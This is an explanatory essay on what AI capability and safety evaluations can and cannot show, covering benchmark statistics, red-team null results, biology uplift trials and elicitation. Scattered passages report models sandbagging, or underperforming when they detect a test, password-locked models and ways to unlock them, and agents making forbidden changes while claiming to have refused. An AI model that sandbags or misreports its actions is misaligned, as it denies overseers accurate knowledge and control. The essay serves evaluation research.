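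A model can be given partial credit even when it shows no intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues looked at six tasks on which small models scored near chance, and found that the larger of these models gave the correct answers a higher probability even though their scores stayed flat. The researchers could not use this progress to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

Testers can also run the task many more times. A model that is 70% reliable at each step completes the 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, so 5,000 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. This is practical only if a computer can check the results and lucky guesses are much rarer than real successes. A more common approach is to allow a few attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI allows 16 attempts on its simulated network attacks.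 That many attempts can reveal an ability that is almost reliable, but would usually miss a weaker one. On the 20-step task, 16 attempts would raise the 90% model's score from 12% to 87%, but the 70% model's score only from 0.08% to 1.3%.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can make an ability appear in a smaller model than usual. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used this effect to predict when an ability would appear without fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how far each amount shifted the point at which the ability appeared, and extrapolated to zero fine-tuning data. They could predict that point accurately using models trained with as little as a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear.

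A fourfold margin in computation is useful but small. PaLM used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so the method might have given no warning about Word in Context, depending on where between the two the ability appeared. The researchers also do not know why fine-tuning moves the point at which an ability emerges. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out something the model can already do. They caution that the method may not carry over to AI agents, which have to combine many skills. Most of the disputed dangerous capabilities also require combining many skills.

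### From under 1% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers accepted a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it solved it completely. The best of the leading AI models at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the worst scored 0.1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

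The scoring made early progress almost invisible. For each level that a model completes, the score is:

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a cap for unusually efficient play. The score for a game is a weighted average over five levels, with the fifth counting five times as much as the first. Suppose a model completes the first three levels of every game but needs four times as many actions as a person. It gets 1/16 of the credit on levels that carry 6/15 of the weight, which comes to 2.5%. If it completes only the first level, at three times the human number of actions, it scores 0.7%. A result below 1% could therefore come from a model that had learned to play a little, slowly.

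A model that scores zero may also be close to succeeding or far from it. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, software that connects a model to a task, to help models manage their record of earlier moves. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The test's designers do not count such results, since a score achieved with a harness built for these games partly reflects the skill of the people who built it. But the comparison shows that an unaided score of 0.0% did not indicate how close the model was to succeeding.

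The later scores look less abrupt when converted to odds. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post by Alberto Romero, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% three months later. If we treat the score as a probability, its odds rose about twentyfold. They rose about twentyfold again with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, even though the first improvement added 7 points and the second added 55. This reading is only suggestive, because the score is not really a probability and three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

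Romero extended the chart's trend line past GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra did score 100% on the setup that uses OpenAI's own memory features, but it was still some way short of that on the standard setup. The difference between setups was already large in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that two memory settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

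ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change". Before the launch, it expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human solver on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules. That makes a sharp rise in scores more likely, because a model that works out the rules goes from almost no credit to nearly full credit.

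A score under 1% in March was good evidence of what those models could do in that setup. It did little to show what models could do half a year later, because even someone who expected rapid progress would have predicted a very low score at the start.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Combining many benchmarks lets forecasters extrapolate even when each test is too hard for some models and too easy for others. Epoch AI merged about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. It then drew a straight trend line through the leading scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

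A forecaster who had extended the line would have predicted an AI with this level of skill, but more than half a year later than it arrived. That is a serious error for someone deciding when to have defences ready, but it is much smaller than the error of a critic who took earlier models' failures to mean the skill was a long way off. CyScenarioBench, one of the benchmarks, counts only complete attacks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0% on it before Mythos Preview scored 29.2%.

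Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed the apparent tie partly to tests that used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. A benchmark can't show which of two models is more capable if it is so easy that both score near the maximum or so hard that both score near zero.

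The scale mostly measures exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The gain in finding flaws, a separate skill, was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so more searching could explain much of the increase. In curl, heavily checked software that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

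In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that it crossed a threshold beyond which such skills became "quite scary". This fits Epoch AI's figures fairly well. A capability can stay close to its trend and still become dangerous quite suddenly if the danger depends on completing whole attacks.

### When missing early signs count

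A weaker model's failures count against a forecast about stronger models if the forecast's proposed mechanism implies that the weaker model should already have an ability it lacks. Often this is a precursor skill, a simpler ability that the predicted one requires.

In the 20-step task, a forecaster might expect reliability per step to rise from 70% in the last model to 90% in the current one and 98% in the next, while her critic thinks it is stuck at 70%. If testers give the current model 20 separate steps and it gets 14 right, that result has a probability of about 0.9% if the forecaster is right and 19% if the critic is. The odds of her view therefore fall to about 1/22 of what they were. Ten failed attempts at the whole task would have reduced them only to about a quarter of what they were. The separate steps are easier to test and more informative, because she makes a definite prediction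 about them.

A skill's absence in weaker systems counts against a forecast only if the predicted capability requires that skill. Bengio and colleagues call AI abilities "jagged" because systems that manage very hard tasks still fail at some that look simple. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. Anyone who assumed that a model must master such games before it can do original mathematics would have confidently but wrongly concluded from the low score that it could not.

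Hacking is a better-founded case, because an attacker who starts from scratch has to both find a flaw and exploit it. According to Epoch AI, the models before Mythos Preview were good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them to run code of their choice. Testing each skill separately would have shown this difference. Their weakness at exploitation was a good reason not to expect complete attacks from them. It counted against a forecast about later models only if the forecast implied that exploitation should already have been improving, and it wasn't. But there were signs of improvement. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes sophisticated hacking skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

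A forecaster can avoid this kind of test by predicting that a capability will arrive with no early signs. The absence of precursors then does not count against her forecast, but she also cannot cite rising precursor scores as evidence for it, since her theory does not make them more likely. She needs some other reason to expect the capability, and a forecast whose support comes from current trends does not have one.

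El Louadi's objection to the intelligence explosion would be stronger if he based it on the absence of precursors. Before AI systems can take over AI research, they should speed up the people who do it. If developers had used ever better models for years without working any faster, that would be real evidence against the forecast, even though nobody expected the explosion to have started yet. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is instead evidence for the forecast.

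## How much does a test that finds nothing show?

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is widely used to test whether AI models refuse to help with dangerous things. If a model gives no harmful answers and the requests work like independent trials, a tester can calculate how much evidence this null result provides.

Let p be the chance that the model behaves dangerously in a single trial, which may depend on its inclination as well as its ability. The chance that one trial shows nothing is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent trials all show nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ.

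### The rule of three

By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they keep is the 95% upper limit, which solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For 520 clean trials, the limit is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer per 174 requests.

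A model can be well below that limit and still do a lot of harm. If its true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, it will pass all 520 trials about 95% of the time (0.9999⁵²⁰). If users send it a million such requests a day, it will give about 100 harmful answers daily. Kaur calls a clean pass by an unsafe model a false certification, and the table shows how likely that is.

| True rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
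|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. That is more than enough for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 trials, since 299 trials keep the risk of false certification below 5%. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 trials, meeting the same standard takes about 3,000 trials, which is more than any of the suites has.

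In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) made a software tool fail at chosen rates to study how language models explain failures. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 series of trials contained a failure. Because Mao had set the rates, it was clear that the series were too short. A tester looking for an unknown danger could get the same result without knowing whether the danger was absent or the test was too short.

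Testers can learn more from each request by measuring how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording one pass or failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, which let them extrapolate. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Testers can use this method to anticipate a failure that nobody has yet seen, although a factor of ten is a wide margin and the method assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones.

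### What a clean result does to the odds

Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated rate of harm and an acceptable rate half as high. Take rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and a test of 520 requests. The detection probability d is the chance of at least one harmful answer at the elevated rate, which is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or 41%. The false-sign probability f is the same chance at the acceptable rate, 1 − 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 23%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then:

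(1 − d) / (1 − f) = (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who was 50% sure that the rate was elevated should still be 44% sure. If the rival hypothesis were that the model never gives a harmful answer, f would be 0 and the ratio would be 0.59.

The next table gives the multiplier for the odds of elevated risk, again for 520 requests.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | After a clean result | After exactly one harmful answer |
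|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result is strong evidence when harm is common, because the tester would expect to see some. At a rate of 1% she expects about five harmful answers, so seeing none cuts the odds of elevated risk to about a fourteenth of what they were. When harm is rare, she expects none at either rate, so a clean result barely changes her estimate. A single harmful answer is then much stronger evidence than a clean result, because it is about twice as likely at the elevated rate.

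A clean result and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. Above that, the clean result is stronger. At 0.2%, for example, a clean result divides the odds by 1.7, while one harmful answer multiplies them by only 1.2. Kaur's main example of a clean result outweighing an observed failure can mislead because it uses a rate of 1%, at which both results favour the acceptable hypothesis. One harmful answer is closer to the two or three that the acceptable hypothesis predicts than to the five expected at the elevated rate.

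The discussion so far concerns how often a model does harm, but many capability forecasts concern whether a model can do something at all. A single success that testers can reproduce nearly settles that. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of such a success with the weakness of a test that finds nothing, because the two are evidence on different questions.

### Sharper tests and positive controls

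Sending more requests is a slow way to gather evidence about rare harms. A tester can instead raise d while keeping f low. Suppose an expert spends a week attacking a model and adapting to its answers, and this succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to one ninth (0.1/0.9) of what they were. If dangerous models respond harmfully to 0.1% of the requests on a fixed list and safe models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much.

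Even if a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, its failure is weak evidence of safety if it also succeeds against 85% of safe ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Even five failed campaigns of this kind would be weaker evidence than one failure of the sharper campaign. Kaur, who made up these rates for illustration, adds that a campaign counts as one trial however many messages the expert sends, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones. An independent repetition has to start afresh, with a different expert or a new random starting point.

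To measure d, a tester needs a positive control, a model she knows has the dangerous ability. If her test usually misses the ability in that model, then not finding it in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability in them.

The rule of three applies to controls too. Suppose a test detects the ability in all 10 control models. The tester cannot conclude that d is 1, since a test that misses the ability in 26% of such models would still have a 5% chance of detecting it in all 10. (With so few trials, the exact limit is somewhat below 3/n.) So d could be as low as 74%, in which case a null result would leave the odds that a model has the ability at about a quarter of their original value, even if the test never gives a false alarm.

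The false-sign probability f is harder to measure, because the tester also needs models that she knows are safe. The value of d measured on the control applies to the model under test only if the two behave alike, and they may not if the model under test underperforms when it detects a test.

### When 520 requests are not 520 trials

Test designers often write many requests from one template. If a model refuses one version it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of requests by the design effect:

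1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of requests in a family, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 requests carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, shows how this can obscure a published result. Anthropic tried 328 requests and judged that the model had responded harmfully to four. If each request counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the rate of harm is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each request and reported only how many requests led to harm. The rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter, can't be calculated from the published numbers.

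Repeating the same task can also reveal problems that adding new tasks does not. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on office tasks, restoring the database before each run and checking it for damage afterwards. In the first part of the study, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but a single run of one of them caused no damage 80% of the time. No combination caused damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, caused damage on one task in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%.

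Khurdi also found that models from one family sometimes made a forbidden change while claiming to have refused. Someone who graded only the conversation would have recorded a safe refusal. Careless grading lowers d no matter how many times a tester repeats the task.

A larger problem is that real use may differ from the test. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies in a language the testers never tried. No number of refusals in English would put an upper limit on how often it complies in the other language. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user requests and found that requests within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones.

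That comparison shows only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. Their designers were trying to imitate attackers, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks quite well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study mathematically when results on some tasks can guarantee anything about a whole family of tasks. In one setting they analyse, the number of tests required depends on how widely the environments differ.

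### Showing that a capability is absent

Evaluators usually try to show that a model can do something. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) examines what it takes to show that a model cannot, or at least that it succeeds less often than a safety threshold p₀. Its one-sided test assumes that the success rate is p₀ or higher and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds so few times that the result would be unlikely at such a rate. If the threshold is 1% and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error, she needs 299 trials without a success, or 473 trials with one.

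A test can also be too small to clear a safe model reliably. A test's power is its chance of reaching a conclusion when that conclusion is true. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and the model's true rate is only 0.1%. A test that requires 299 trials without a success would clear this model just 74% of the time, because at least one success would occur in the other 26% of runs. A test of 628 trials that allows up to two successes would clear it 97% of the time.

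Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential method, in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it is extreme enough. In this example, the ratio compares a success rate of 1% with one of 0.1%. Each failed attempt by the model multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, and each success multiplies it by 10. If the tester stops when the ratio reaches 1/19 or 19, each kind of error has a probability of about 5%. She can clear the model after 326 failures in a row, and each success means she needs about 254 more failures. On average, she needs roughly 400 trials to clear it instead of 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report needing up to 40% fewer trials when the capability is absent.

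Testing for several capabilities raises the standard again, because each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by mistake. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, the permitted risk for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of clean trials needed for each rises from 299 to 528.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to test the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Comparing two models takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that AdvBench would have only a 23% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. For an 80% chance, testers would need about 3,700 requests per model.

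### Do AI models help novices in the laboratory?

Some dangerous capabilities depend on what people can do with a model's help. Researchers measure this with human uplift trials, which compare people with access to AI to people without it. The 153-participant trial that CSIS cited is the largest public one on laboratory biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Assessors judged the results without knowing each participant's group. The preregistered main outcome was completing a sequence of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24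 to 2.62.

The interval excludes an effect in which AI made novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to finish, but it does not exclude a doubling. It also includes the effect the researchers had planned for, success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which is a ratio of 2.1. They had chosen the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting that effect, but far fewer people finished than they expected, so the trial had much less power.

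In an uplift trial, power is the detection probability d for an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If f is the usual 5%, a non-significant result multiplies the odds of a doubling, compared with no effect, by 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, and the odds of a tripling by 0.28. The actual counts are stronger evidence against these effects, since slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Given nine successes overall, four of them in the AI group, the odds of a doubling are multiplied by about 0.42 and those of a tripling by about 0.16. Someone who had considered a doubling and no effect equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 30%.

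Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. If 27% had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. So the trial is strong evidence against the prediction that a quarter of novices would succeed with the AI of mid-2025, but only moderate evidence against the prediction that AI would roughly double their chances.

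Unlike the main outcome, partial progress favored the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.) This suggests that AI helped modestly, though the interval includes no help. If the success rate without AI stayed the same, a new trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026).

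Most earlier trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. In a trial with five people in each group, three successes with AI and none without it would not be significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would put all three in the AI group 8% of the time. If AI tripled the success rate from 20% to 60%, such a trial would detect the improvement only 14% of the time.

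Small trials can still lead to confident statements. The AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with another company's model by having novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure on paper. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites the small number of participants and an extreme outlier as reasons for concluding only that neither model offers "material bio uplift". Those are reasons to call the trial inconclusive. They don't support the company's conclusion, though poor plans from every participant might.

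*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety before a trial begins, and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, the researchers should use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues' main result could support a claim that AI did not triple novices' chances of finishing, but it could not rule out a doubling.

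Computer-based studies have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of this interval is almost exactly the high end of the laboratory study's interval. The two results are compatible because Zhang's tasks involved no laboratory work.

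One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR, says that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, but that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate what happens outside them. For instance, participants may not have used the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Four new leading models also came out during the trial.

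How far the null result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked manual skill, better written advice might not help much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had implied that 56 people in the AI group reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, which raises the success rate at that stage from 21% to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so the trial is weaker evidence of what novices could do with those newer models.

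## Could a capability be present without showing in tests?

If a model fails all 299 attempts at a task, the tester has learned that it rarely succeeds with her prompts, tools and time limit. The same model may do much better under other conditions. Whether her result is evidence about its performance under those conditions depends on what it means for a model to have an ability.

### Competence and performance

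Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may misjudge a vase when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the skill.

Language models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions unstable output, ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses a model that receives the word "strawberry" as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. If it gets a question about those letters wrong, the mistake is closer to a failure of perception than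 of reasoning.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They do not assume that models have intentions. In their test, a model is trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the tester changes one of the numbers, but not when she only rewords the question. A model that gives the same refusal to every sum isn't trying, so its failures are no evidence about whether it can add. Failures do count as evidence that a model can't add if its wrong answers vary with the numbers, because it is then trying.

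By this definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions when it tries. So no number of failures can refute the claim that a model has an ability, because another prompt or setting might still work.

A system can also succeed on a test without having the capability being tested. A program that produces random words will occasionally print the right answer, and a model may have memorised the answer during training. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

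Tests are often said to give only lower bounds on ability because, luck and memorisation aside, a success is stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success shows a model can do at least that much, but that a failure is not strong evidence of inability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model.

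*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model cannot tell two questions apart and they have no correct answer in common, it must get at least one of them wrong. A test that includes both questions will therefore expose the weakness. A model may still answer badly even if it can tell them apart.

### Capabilities that nobody tests for

The simplest reason tests miss a capability is that none of them covers it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully popular benchmarks cover the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the requirements of the EU AI Act into commitments for developers. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that matter for severe risks.

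The team gathered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tests. The team compared three AI models' labels with the experts' and chose the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

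| Category in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | over 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

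These benchmarks have a detection probability d of zero for the last three capabilities, which are central to fears of losing control of AI. A model could have any of them without its scores showing it.

Prandi and colleagues audited widely used general benchmarks and left out those for coding and mathematics. The audit also did not cover specialised tests, such as AISI's simulated network attacks, so it does not show that these abilities go untested.

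The zeros could also be due to the AI judge missing relevant questions. It found 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. At that rate, if five relevant questions existed and the judge's misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be under 0.1%. But 76% is an average over all the capabilities. The experts' sample probably contained no questions about evading oversight, so the team had no positive control for that category.

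### Getting less than a model's best

Even with a suitable test, testers may draw out only part of what a model can do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured several ways this happens. They ran six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with far more computation than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer.

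**Prompting.** On HLE, the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. The researchers then prompted the models to refine their answers or try a different approach, without telling them whether they had been right. The share of questions with at least one correct answer rose to about 33%. It reached about 50% when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right. Extra guesses explain some of this gain, although the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions. An attacker who can run code to see whether it works gets similar feedback, but someone asking for expert advice usually does not.

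Testers usually limit how many tokens, or pieces of words, a model may process at run time. Raising the limit on HLE from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased the average score from about 30% to 42%. This gain overlaps with the previous one, because a higher limit also allows the model to produce more answers.

A model's test score can depend on the tools it is given. In an extreme case, a Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game from 0.0% to 97.1%.

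Some abilities appear only after further training (fine-tuning). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied eleven models that researchers had trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. On a scale where a model's locked score is 0% and its honest score is 100%, the paper's new method, which changes the model's internal activity, raised the models to between 94% and 101%. Fine-tuning did about as well.

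When a capability appears after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed it or taught it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The amount of training helps to tell these apart, because a few examples are unlikely to teach a complex skill from scratch. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability from a small number of correct examples.

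People can also find better ways to use a model long after its developers have finished testing it. For example, two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without changing the model itself. In an older cybersecurity example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark. With new software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

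*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on certain tasks for AI agents, changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes of model version. Readers of a published score often cannot judge how much effort went into elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported benchmark results. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not say how many answers the model could submit.

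### When extra effort stops helping

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed tests cannot prove a model lacks an ability, but they go too far in saying that tests cannot establish upper bounds at all. Testers can increase their effort and see whether the score keeps rising. If it does, the score is only a lower bound. If it levels off, a much higher score becomes less likely, because a model with a lot of untapped ability would probably have improved with the extra effort.

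Suppose that ten times the computation would noticeably raise the scores of 80% of models with a large hidden ability and 10% of models without one. If a model's score stays flat, the odds that it has a hidden ability fall to 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of what they were. If the extra computation would raise the scores of only 20% of models with a hidden ability, the odds fall to 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of what they were.

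McFadyen and colleagues tried two kinds of extra effort. They raised the token limit above the usual level, and they split a fixed number of tokens among ten independent runs, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | Gain from a higher token limit (percentage points) | One long run → ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 (16 million to 30 million tokens) | 67% → 70% |
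| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | 66% → 72% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | 50% → 78% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 (1 million to 10 million) | 63% → 65% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | 42% → 61% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, neither more tokens nor repeated attempts helped much, so a score of about 70% is probably close to the most these methods can get from these models. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference, but ten separate attempts raised the success rate by 28 points, so the failure of one method doesn't show that another would fail too. Part of that gain comes from taking the best of ten varied answers, and a patient could not easily tell which one was best. The FrontierMath figures are based on only twelve problems.

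Scores for some dangerous capabilities have not levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results from 71 hacking challenges, and all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, also rose with the budget. A larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a benchmark for defenders. A failed hacking test with a small budget is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks, so a tester who keeps the budget fixed may miss more with each generation.

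A flat curve can also precede a sudden jump. In the password experiments, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the researchers' intervention passed a certain strength. Someone who had increased it gradually and stopped early would have concluded that further effort was useless. Levelling off is strong evidence only if the ability would have improved gradually with the kind of effort the testers increased.

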